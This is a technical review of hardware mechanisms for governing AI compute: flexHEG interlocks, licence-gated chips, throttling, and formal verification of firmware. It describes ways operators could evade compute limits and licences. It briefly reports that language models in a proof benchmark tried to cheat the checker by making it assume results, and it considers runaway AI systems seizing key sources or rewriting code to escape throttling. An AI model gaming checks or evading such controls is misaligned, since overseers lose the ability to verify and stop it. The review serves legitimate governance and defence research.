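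Integrated hardware is the most secure option, but it also gives the manufacturer the most influence over the result. This may be acceptable when a government regulates companies in its own country, but it is harder to accept in a treaty between rivals, where the manufacturer may answer to one of the parties. Integrated hardware would also take years to reach most data centres. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose starting with a modified network card in a tamper-evident enclosure.

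### One job from submission to result

The components that Petrie and Aarne describe separately fit together into one sequence. Suppose a hospital wants to run a medical model on a flexHEG that accepts only approved workloads.

1. The hospital's server sends the program and the weights towards the accelerator, and both reach the interlock.
2. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the program and a hash of the weights.
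3. It looks up this pair of hashes in its list of approved workloads, which the responsible authorities have signed.
4. If the pair is on the list, the interlock lets the job start. If not, it withholds the command to start.
5. As the job runs, the interlock encrypts the results so that only permitted recipients can read them.
6. The guarantee processor signs a record of the job, which Petrie and colleagues call a "receipt". It can include the two hashes, the amount of computing and the version of the rules.

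The hospital can show the receipt to a regulator. If the receipt would reveal too much, the guarantee processor can sign a shorter statement, for example that the device complied with a set of rules throughout March. Receipts can also support claims about what did not happen. If the receipts from a data centre account for all its computing capacity, and none of the jobs they record contributed to a large training run, the owner has not used those chips for one.

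Step 2 is harder than it looks, because the driver may translate a program into the chip's own instructions only when the job starts. The authorities would have to approve the translated version for each chip model and driver, or approve the earlier version and make sure that nobody had tampered with the translation.

No step requires a proof that the model is safe. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models as "safe", but the signature would only record the authorities' decision, perhaps made after testing. A flexHEG could run one version of the two-weight network described earlier and refuse the other, because their weights have different hashes, but the hashes do not show which version is safer. If the authorities approved the less safe version, the device would run it and refuse the safer one.

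An approved list therefore extends secure boot from firmware to programs and weights, and adds a signed report. This is still an improvement over today's H100. An approved list is much harder to evade than a list of banned models, because changing a single weight produces a new hash that isn't on the banned list. For the same reason, a developer who changes an approved model even slightly needs a new approval.

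Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that approvals nobody can withdraw are risky, because a model's dangers may emerge long after its release. They also note that users can put an approved model to harmful use.

A list of hashes can't cover training, because the weights change at every step to values nobody knows in advance. A rule for training has to refer to something else, such as the amount of computation.

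### Counting operations across many accelerators

Regulators already use the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable a model is. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But regulators rely on developers to report the figure. A developer could claim that most of a data centre is serving customers when all of it is training one model, or present one long training run as several unrelated short ones.

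Petrie and Aarne's method counts every operation that could have influenced a given result. The main difficulty is double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. The true total is 3,000. But if each device kept only a running total and added whatever total arrived with new data, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

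The interlocks avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each accelerator. At the start, the operator switches every accelerator off and on to clear its memory, and each interlock sets its counter to zero. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches its whole log. The receiving interlock adds entries for any accelerators missing from its own log. Where both logs have an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher number.

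The first three rows of this table follow Petrie and Aarne's example, and the rest extend it to a third accelerator, C.

| Event | A's log | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | C: 0 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | C: 0 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | C: 0 |
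| A performs 500 more and sends its result to C, which performs 700 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000, C: 700 |
| B sends C its earlier result | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000, C: 700 |

In the last row, B's log still lists A at 2,000, but C keeps the higher figure of 2,500 that it already has. C's total is 2,500 + 1,000 + 700 = 4,200, which is exactly the number of operations the three accelerators performed. B's total stays at 3,000, which is also correct because B received nothing from A after A's last 500 operations, so those operations could not have influenced B's data. A log covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

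A developer could try to evade a limit on operations per run by saving half-trained weights outside the system, restarting everything and loading the weights again as if they were new training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock record the hash and size of all data from outside. The data could then be used only after an auditor confirmed where it came from or a waiting period passed. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, they estimate a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations through a series of runs. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, but the interlock would keep a running total of them.

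The method assumes that each interlock has a count of the operations its accelerator has performed. The accelerator's own counters could supply this, but the interlock is supposed to treat the accelerator as untrusted. Adding up the operations in the kernels sent to the accelerator gives the right count only if it runs them as sent, and power use gives only an estimate. The interlock can therefore measure data movement much more independently of the accelerator than it can count operations.

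Even with an exact count, a developer could get around the limit by training several smaller networks, each below it, and combining them into a larger system that sends each question to the most suitable network. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model, so they suggest setting limits low enough to account for this workaround.

### Who can change the rules

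Because AI changes quickly, the guarantee processor must accept new rules after it leaves the factory. Petrie and Aarne would require at least *k* of *n* named parties, such as governments, to sign an update, whereas a phone update needs only one company's signature.

Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five parties. The guarantee processor checks each signature against the update, ignores signatures from outsiders, and counts each party only once. It accepts the update when it has three valid signatures.

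With this threshold, two parties cannot impose a rule on the other three or block one that the other three support. If the threshold rises to four, any two can block an update, including an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. For example, replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures.

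An update could also change the list of parties, so three of the five could remove the other two unless changes to the list needed more signatures than ordinary updates. The designers could protect a minority with a basic set of permissions that no update could remove, such as the right to run small jobs. But if that permanent part contained a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation. Dalrymple's original version would also have limited what future rules could contain, for instance by forbidding rules that make devices report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues think early devices probably can't do this, because the designers would first have to define terms such as "backdoor" formally.

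A signed update still has to be installed. If the device is only for verification, an owner may keep the old rules, and the signed reports will show which version is in use. To force owners to update, designers could make the device work only with a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version.

The parties also need to know that the device does nothing except apply the agreed rules. A state that helped design or manufacture it could hide a flaw to exploit later, or a secret command to disable a rival's chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor's design and code to be public. Inspectors could pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare them with the published design. Using a separate processor makes this easier because it can be far simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can publish everything without revealing the accelerator's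 trade secrets.

They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following any two that agree. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to approve a forbidden job, although Petrie and Aarne note that a compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the accelerator's work. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Its regular structure may make unauthorised changes easier to find.

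### How close the design is to working hardware

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and groups them into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing use, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative, and gave some a different rating for each version. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view.

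The mechanisms that are ready now, such as cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls, mostly work through institutions rather than through the chip. Those that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as counting operations on the chip or proving how a developer trained a model, are among the least mature. Ansari rates flexHEG operation counting and flexHEG verification as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He rates control of training runs by several parties as speculative. He also notes that nobody has published how much an accelerator would slow down if a guarantee processor handled all its traffic.

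These ratings summarise published claims rather than test results. For flexHEG verification, Ansari relies partly on the designers' statement that they are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible". His review is still a useful check on the designers, who hoped for a system ready to deploy at scale by 2027. He suggests adapting the counters on existing chips for domestic regulation, where companies are likely to cooperate, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

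Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype, but it is an external device that measures power use in detail, so it does not test the interlock. A more recent prototype from outside the flexHEG project tests one function that an interlock would need. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate on a small FPGA, between an ordinary processor and an accelerator for matrix multiplication. The processor normally starts a job by writing 12 short commands to the accelerator, which say where the inputs, weights and outputs are in memory and how large the matrices are. In WADJET, a separate authority encrypts all the commands together and adds a sequence number and a code that reveals any change. The gate checks the whole job before passing any commands to the accelerator, and rejects the job if its sequence number is not higher than the last one accepted.

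El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small language model that needs 210 jobs for each run. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 he had altered or repeated. It delayed each job by about 10 microseconds, and the jobs typically took 0.7 to 2.1 milliseconds. In a separate software simulation, he tested a simpler rule that checked each command separately. When he combined the first part of one approved job with the rest of another, the accelerator started a job that nobody had approved in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. An interlock would therefore need to check the whole job before releasing any of it.

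This is good evidence that a small circuit can enforce an approved list of jobs on an unmodified accelerator. But the accelerator is tiny compared with an H100, and El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope. The gate also checks only the weights' address in memory, so it would still release the job if hostile software put a different model at the approved address. To enforce a list of approved models, it would also have to hash the weights and prevent anyone from changing them between the check and the run.

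## Designs in which the chip stops without a valid licence

A flexHEG has to examine each job before the accelerator runs it. In a simpler family of designs, the chip runs any job its owner loads as long as it has a valid compute licence, and it stops or slows down when the licence expires.

### Tokens that keep a chip running

In *Crypto-fed Computation* (2022), the physicist Anthony Aguirre described AI chips that would need a steady supply of cryptographic keys. Without the keys, the chips would slow to a small fraction of their normal speed or stop. The supplier could stop a runaway AI system by withholding keys, without having to send a command, and the system could keep going only by taking over the source of the keys. The supplier would also learn how much computing each customer used.

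Aguirre, who says chip security is not his field, sketched several ways to make a chip stop without a valid licence. The chip could deduct credit for each batch of operations from a digital wallet that the supplier tops up, or exchange signed messages with a separate controller that grants or refuses each request. The manufacturer could also build a list of hashes into each chip. The chip would unlock a set number of operations when it received a secret number whose hash was on the list, and each number would work only once. This design is simple enough to put directly into circuits, but the chip could never perform more operations than its list allowed.

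Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a version of this idea called a "crypto drip". A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them to its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut down every AI system that depended on them by no longer issuing them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare such systems to dangerous bacteria that scientists breed to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape the laboratory.

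### A licence, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version of "offline licensing" for existing chips. Two US think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had described offline licensing earlier that year. CNAS (2024) suggested that firmware updates could link a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can carry the licence to it on a physical drive.

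Petrie's licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number, the regulator's signature and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. After secure boot, the firmware checks that the licence is for this chip, that the signature is genuine and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used. It then records the number and lets the chip work until the allowance runs out.

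The record of used licences has to be in memory that the owner can't alter. For chips without such memory, Petrie proposes using a fresh random number instead. A renewal would then go as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number, *r*, and includes it in a request for more computing time.
2. The owner passes the request to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a message containing *r* and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles.
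4. The chip uses the authority's public key to check the signature, and confirms that the message contains *r*.
5. The chip adds 10^15 to its meter and discards *r*, so the same licence cannot work twice.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and needs a new licence.

An allowance of 10^15 cycles, the figure in Petrie's example licence, would keep an Nvidia A100 running at 1,410 megahertz for about eight days.

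Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 probably has the security features an operating licence requires. He estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, though he had no access to the chip's internal design. More than two years later, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described the operating licence as a proposal and reported CNAS's view that existing versions of the technology would need hardening.

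Petrie accepts that an owner with the right equipment might defeat a firmware lock. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats such locks as a way to supplement export controls by reducing the expected number of smuggled chips that work. A lock that disables most smuggled chips is still useful for that purpose, but it would be much less reassuring in a treaty with a state that had the means to break it.

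### What the chip has to count

A licence with an expiry date is useless if the owner can set back the chip's clock. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest giving programs an expiry date and the hardware a clock to enforce it, but they don't explain how to make the clock trustworthy. A chip that had been in storage would need a battery-powered clock or a signed message from outside to establish the date.

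Counting clock cycles avoids this problem. Petrie chose cycles because all AI chips can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been running. Most chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed. He concedes that it is generally difficult to stop an owner from tampering with the meter.

But cycles pass only while the chip is running, so an owner who expects a ban could save unused licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Fresh random numbers make licences harder to store, but an owner could still request licences faster than the chip used them and build up a large balance on the meter. Aguirre noticed the same weakness in his own scheme. The authority therefore has to limit both how often it grants licences and the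 size of each one.

Memory also limits how many licences a chip can use. A chip could record each used licence by permanently changing one bit, but Petrie thinks current chips may have only tens or hundreds of suitable bits to spare. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so a regulator might have to wait that long for a chip to stop. Restarts would use up the bits faster, because in Petrie's design the chip loses any unused allowance when it loses power.

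### Thousands of small locks

A firmware lock depends on a few components, and an attacker who defeats one may unlock the whole chip. A flexHEG has a similar weakness in its guarantee processor, which Ansari calls a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across the chip instead.

Designers would add thousands of small circuits called security blocks to the chip. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. It also performs a simple task that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address. A block without a licence stops doing its task, and the chip's calculations fail.

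The blocks would be tiny. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, and the random number generator fewer than 100. At four transistors per gate, and with some room for the other parts, Petrie arrives at 40,000 transistors per block. The total for 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

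This estimate assumes that transistors are as dense in the blocks as in the rest of the chip, and it leaves out the extra wiring. Even if the true share of the area were several times larger, it would still be small. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. If the attacker had to defeat all 10,000, and each attempt had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of defeating them all would be 0.99^10,000, or less than 1 in 10^43. But identical blocks share any design flaw, so a method that defeats one may defeat them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no random numbers and some that use no cryptography.

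All these blocks need licences, and Petrie's calculations assume a million chips and two licences per block per day. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the authority would have to sign about 230,000 licences every second. Each renewal would also send 10,000 random numbers of 128 bits out of the chip, a total of 160 kilobytes, although Petrie puts it at about 10. He acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry that the channel carrying these numbers could also leak their data.

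Petrie has published a design rather than a prototype. Accelerator companies would have to build the blocks into new chips, which would take years to replace the old ones.

### Slowing a chip down

Switching off a chip also stops any harmless work on it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) look for a way to slow down AI with little effect on other programs. They restrict the chip's memory system rather than its arithmetic circuits. Their targets include the L2 cache, a store of data on the chip that all its processing cores use, and what GPU designers call shared memory, a smaller store inside each core.

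A language model first processes the user's whole prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece. These stages use memory differently, so Ma and Forzani tested them separately on a simulated A100. They cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level, except for the cache's response time, which they made eight times longer.

| Restriction | Speed lost while processing the prompt | Speed lost while writing the answer |
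|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower response from the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Less data per second from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

With an 80% loss of speed, the work takes five times as long. No restriction in the table has a large effect on both stages, so a chip would need at least two of them. Each restriction would need little hardware, about 10,000 one-bit storage cells or fewer. Shrinking the cache took the longest to have its full effect, about 80,000 cycles. That is about 57 microseconds on an A100, not the 50 milliseconds printed in the paper.

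Ma and Forzani also simulated six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing. The three cache restrictions slowed these far less than they slowed the language model. The shared-memory restriction also mainly slowed the language model, but it did slow a scientific program that relies heavily on shared memory. Disabling some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

These promising results come from simulations of running AI models. Ma and Forzani did not test training or build a chip. Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, designed the shared-memory restriction as circuit code and evaluated it. Ma and Forzani leave open how anyone would detect dangerous behaviour and trigger the restrictions. They argue that an AI system could recover little speed by rewriting its own code, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available resources, but they did not test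 this.

The restrictions are triggered by a pattern of memory use, so they would slow a hospital's language model as much as a criminal's. An owner could also make up for the lost speed by using more chips. Five chips running at a fifth of the normal speed could answer as many separate questions as one chip at full speed, though each answer would take longer.

### Licences for particular code and weights

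An ordinary licence identifies a chip and an amount of use, but not what the chip runs. A licensed chip would accept the list-adding kernel without its guard, and it would run either version of the two-weight network. By signing the licence, the authority approves only the chip's continued use. The licence provides no measurement of the code or proof about it.

Petrie sees this as a practical advantage. Firmware that doesn't need to tell workloads apart is probably simpler than the cryptocurrency mining restrictions Nvidia introduced on some of its GPUs in 2021.

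An authority could make a licence more specific by adding the hashes of a program and a set of weights to the message it signs. The chip would then check the program and weights against those hashes, as a flexHEG checks them against its approved list. Petrie mentions licences for specific weights as future work. His current security blocks could not enforce such licences, because a circuit that directs small pieces of data never has the whole file of weights to check. The chip would also need something like a flexHEG's interlock to stop its owner from replacing the weights after the check.

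Wired (2024) reported on a demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the security company Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of a single AI model. A scheme like this can protect a developer's model, but it doesn't stop the chip's owner from running a different one.

Licences can also influence what a chip runs without the chip checking anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests renewing a licence only if the chip reports its activity, its location or its compliance with other limits. The authority could read an attestation report from the past week and refuse the next licence if it found a forbidden job. Attestation reports would then have consequences, but only after the forbidden job had run.

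### When the licence issuer fails

Whoever controls the licences can stop lawful work as easily as dangerous work. This could cause harm in many fields. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that contain the company's GPUs.

The authority's private key is the most obvious weak point. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were destroyed, nobody could issue any. In Petrie's firmware design, the matching public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with a signed update. His embedded design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits, which prevents an attacker from substituting another key but also prevents the authority from replacing it if the private key is lost or stolen. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for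 different batches of chips, which would limit the damage.

Requiring several signatures on each licence, as a flexHEG would for its updates, makes it harder to forge licences with stolen keys. But if every party must sign, a single refusal or lost key stops every chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares multiparty control over large training runs to "distributing a veto".

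An outage that prevents licence renewal could stop chips just as a refusal would. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. But longer licences delay an emergency stop. If chips always hold between six and seven days of allowance, lawful users can get through a six-day outage, but a chip the authority wants to stop can keep running for up to a week. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes revoking the offline licences of those who break compute limits. For a chip with no network connection, the authority can only refuse the next licence, because it cannot take back an allowance the chip already holds.

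A hostile issuer is harder to guard against. A government with sole control of the key could shut down the data centres of a foreign rival or a domestic critic by refusing them licences, and every refusal would be technically valid. Requiring multiple signatures protects against this abuse only if the signatories are independent of one another. In describing his embedded design, Petrie sets aside the question of how authorities should decide whom to license. In his earlier paper, he argued that chipmakers could deliver licences but should probably not decide who gets them, because they might approve customers to avoid bad publicity.

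*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats licensing as a future option for cases where the risks from AI warrant it or governments are dealing with less trusted parties. Aguirre notes that if a chip slowed down instead of stopping when its licence ran out, its owner could keep working, though much less effectively. This would reduce the harm from an outage or an unfair refusal, but it would also leave some computing power to anyone the authority had good reason to stop.

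## What has been proved about real hardware and firmware

Every design above depends on some code that must not fail, such as the program that checks licences, hashes or proofs. This code could be fairly small, and researchers have proved programs of several thousand lines correct. The most thorough example is seL4, an operating-system core that controls what every other program on a machine may do.

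### How the seL4 team proved an operating-system core

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers moved as much as they could, including device drivers, out of the core and into ordinary programs. A program needs a token called a capability to use a piece of memory or send a message. If seL4 enforces these tokens correctly, a hostile program can damage only what its tokens let it reach.

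Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that links several descriptions of the same system:

1. An abstract specification states what each request to seL4 should do, without saying how.
2. The developers wrote a working prototype in the language Haskell, and a tool translated it into a second, more detailed specification that includes the algorithms.
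3. They then wrote the real system by hand in C, which runs faster.
4. They proved that the C program does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows.
5. Automatic tools compared the compiled binary with the C code.

This relationship between descriptions, called refinement, let the team prove security properties using the simpler abstract specification and then carry them down to the C code. They proved that a program cannot change data without the right capability, and that seL4 can isolate programs so that no information passes between them through the channels in the model. These later proofs took much less effort than the first one.

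Published figures for the effort differ because they count different things. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified, and 200,000 lines of proof. It puts the whole project, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years. In the blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), seL4 developer Gernot Heiser objects to the common claim that verification alone took 20 person-years. He says that total includes reusable libraries, and that verifying seL4 itself took 11 person-years. People wrote 165,000 lines of the proof, and tools generated the rest.

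By Heiser's figures, a person-year of verification covered about 770 lines of seL4's C code, and each line needed about 19 lines of proof. The proof work continued after the first proof because the developers kept changing seL4, and by 2014 they were maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The maker of a verified AI chip would likewise have to update its proofs with every firmware update.

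### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The seL4 developers publish a list of everything their proof assumes. This table sorts the list by what each assumption concerns.

| Assumption | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The axioms of the logic do not contradict each other | Mathematics |
| The proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, has checked this proof correctly | Mathematics and the checking software |
| The team has identified every condition under which seL4's own memory behaves normally | The completeness of the mathematical model |
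| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | Unproved software |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave seL4 in the right initial state | Unproved software |
| The temporary stores that speed up memory access do not change seL4's behaviour | Unproved software and the physical device |
| The hardware matches the model, stays within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it | The physical device |
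| Other devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | The physical device and its drivers |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | The physical device |

Only the proof that secrets do not leak needs the last assumption, which the seL4 developers know is false because the model leaves out timing. They consider the first two very unlikely to fail. Isabelle/HOL has only a small amount of code that people have to trust, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the software and hardware assumptions instead.

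Two of these matter especially for AI chips. The current proof leaves out start-up, when secure boot happens, although the team proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. Accelerators write directly to a server's memory, so adding one to a computer that runs seL4 would put the proof in doubt until somebody verified the accelerator's driver.

### Drones, roots of trust and GPU firmware

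HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, applied formal methods to the control software of drones and other vehicles. In the talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple dates it to 2013–2017 and says it showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. He thinks a defender who uses formal verification can eventually win in software, however capable the attacker. He excludes physical attacks and supply-chain sabotage from this claim, and he is much less sure that hardware can be secured.

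In the best-known HACMS test, security specialists who already controlled part of an unmanned helicopter's computer failed to disrupt its flight. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof. The proofs, however, cover only the components the teams verified and the kinds of attack their models included. HACMS is good evidence that verified components can protect a real vehicle, but the vehicle's control software is far simpler than the software on an AI server.

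A chip's root of trust is a more direct comparison. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for one, so anyone can try to prove things about them. Caliptra's founders, which include Nvidia, intend it for data-centre chips. Engineers have used automatic tools to check properties of individual circuit blocks, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University has proved cryptographic routines for OpenTitan correct. Proving a signature-checking routine correct does not show that the start-up code always calls it, or that the code stops when the signature is wrong.

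Nvidia has written some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for proving properties of programs. SPARK's tools can prove that a program never makes certain errors, such as writing past the end of a list. This is much less than the seL4 team proved, because firmware without such errors may still load the wrong file. Most of Nvidia's firmware is closed, so outsiders can't check proofs about it.

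The next table compares these results with the layers of an AI server.

| Layer | What people have proved | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator circuits | Individual units, such as those for arithmetic | A proof of a whole accelerator |
| Root of trust and firmware | Parts of open designs, and the absence of some errors in some Nvidia firmware | A complete proof that outsiders can check against the code on an H100 |
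| Operating system | seL4, on certain processors | A proof of Linux, which AI servers normally run |
| Driver | Nothing comparable to seL4 | Dalrymple lists moving Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them as future work |
| Kernels on the accelerator | Short programs, such as the list-adding example | Proofs for the large and changing collection that AI developers use |
| Weights | Limits on the outputs of small networks | A proof that a large language model behaves acceptably |

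A licence check or a flexHEG does not need a proof of every layer. If the guarantee processor is separate and controls the only path to the accelerator, its designers could verify the processor's small program and treat Linux and the driver as hostile. A rule that the accelerator may run only proved software would require far more proof, because it also covers the firmware and every kernel.

### Why longer specifications cost more than longer programs

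Heiser calls the number of lines of proof per line of code a meaningless measure of progress, though people often use it, because it doesn't account for how much the proof establishes. In his example, a weak specification for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers might require only that the output be a list of the same length in increasing order. A program that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it.

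Also requiring every number in the output to appear in the input rules out that program. But a program that turned 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 would still pass. A full specification must also require each number to appear equally often in both lists. The proof gets longer with each new condition, even though the code stays the same.

Heiser cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the length of a hand-guided proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. seL4's specification has 4,900 lines. If the pattern held, a specification ten times as long would need 100 times as much proof, or 16.5 million lines. At the seL4 team's pace of 15,000 lines per person-year, that would take about 1,100 person-years.

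Dividing a system into independent parts reduces the total amount of proof needed. Ten parts, each with a specification as long as seL4's, would need ten times as much proof as seL4 instead of 100 times. This is a best case, since someone must also prove that the parts work together. seL4 would be hard to divide because almost everything in it depends on everything else. An accelerator's software has more natural boundaries, such as those between compute kernels, but its designers did not choose them to make proofs easier.

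Automatic provers, which search for a proof by themselves from a programmer's hints, save some of this labour. Ironclad, a verified system with 7,000 lines of code, needed about 33,000 lines of proof. But its specification is shorter than seL4's, and Heiser sees "a snowball's chance in hell" that automatic provers will soon handle anything as complex as seL4. His prediction applies less to language models, which can write the same step-by-step proofs that people write.

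### What the 96% figure measures

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that AI's success rate at proving programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The figures come from a paper he co-wrote, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on 782 programs in Dafny, the language that Tegmark and Liu used for binary addition. People had already written the programs and their specifications. The models had to supply the hints, such as loop invariants, that Dafny's automatic checker needs to complete a proof.

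The figure therefore measures proofs of existing code, as Tegmark acknowledges in the talk. It also counts a program as solved if any of several models succeeded. Together, the models solved 757 programs (96.8%), while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89%. The earlier 68% came from one model, so the like-for-like improvement is from 68% to 89%.

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean the harder task of writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models had up to five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

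| Task | Language | Number of tasks | Best single model | Any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove an existing program | Dafny | 782 | 89% | 97% |
| Write a program and its proof | Dafny | about 2,300 | 68% | 82% |
| Write a program and its proof | Rust, with the Verus checker | about 2,200 | 31% | 44% |
| Write a program and its proof | Lean | about 2,400 | 18% | 27% |

The Rust result may be the most relevant to firmware. Dafny lets programmers use whole numbers of any size, but a Verus proof about Rust code must deal with the processor's integers, which have a maximum value. The binary search bug came from that limit. The models also did poorly on tasks involving arithmetic on very large numbers, which public-key signatures rely on. At least one model solved 48% of these 62 tasks in Dafny, but only 5%, or three tasks, in Rust, even with ten attempts at each.

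Most of the tasks require a single function, and a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines. Longer solutions failed more often. Writing the code was usually easy for the models, but writing the proof was hard.

Some successful proofs also established less than intended. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. They also had to block attempts to cheat, such as using a command that makes the checker assume the result. A chip that accepted AI-written proofs would also have to reject such commands and get its specification from someone other than the program's author.

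### From contest problems to working systems

AI has done better at proving mathematical theorems. Bursuc and colleagues report that in 2025 Seed-Prover, a specialised system, solved 99.6% of the contest problems in MiniF2F. The best result in mid-2024 was about 50%. The 27% for programs in Lean came from tests under very different conditions. Those tests gave general-purpose models a few attempts, whereas Harmonic, another company, used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on olympiad problems. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did poorly at Lean programs mainly because developers had trained them on mathematics.

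Work on AI-written proofs has since moved towards code that people use. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) includes Dalek Bench, which tests whether a model can complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. This is closer to the work of maintaining seL4, where a new proof has to fit definitions and results that other people wrote. Tegmark says his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation are verifying the messaging app Signal with help from AI tools.

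Short proofs clearly take less human work than they used to, since a model can now write many of them without help. The models in the 2025 tests, including GPT-5, are more than a year old, so their scores probably understate what AI can do in late 2026. But success rates on short programs can't be converted into the number of person-years needed to verify a large one. A fairer test of the claim would be whether AI can produce a proof as extensive as seL4's for a driver or a GPU's main firmware, and then keep it valid through a year of updates.

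### Can formal methods cover a whole chip?

Chip companies adopted formal methods early because they can rarely repair a circuit after selling it. In an online exchange with Omohundro, a chip designer argued that this experience is discouraging, because even with such strong incentives, and designs that deal only in ones and zeros, engineers can formally verify only small parts of a chip. They test the rest by simulating it with random inputs. The designer cited a 2023 proof that a circuit divides correctly, which took a computer 7.5 hours for 64-bit numbers.

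Testing could not have established what that proof did, because two 64-bit inputs have 2^128 possible combinations, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Omohundro replied that a proof is equally valid however long it takes to find, and another commenter added that engineers need to spend the 7.5 hours only once. Omohundro accepted that the search methods behind such proofs become impractical as circuits grow. But he argued that a chip's engineers must already have reasons to believe their design works, and that AI could turn those reasons into a formal proof of the whole design.

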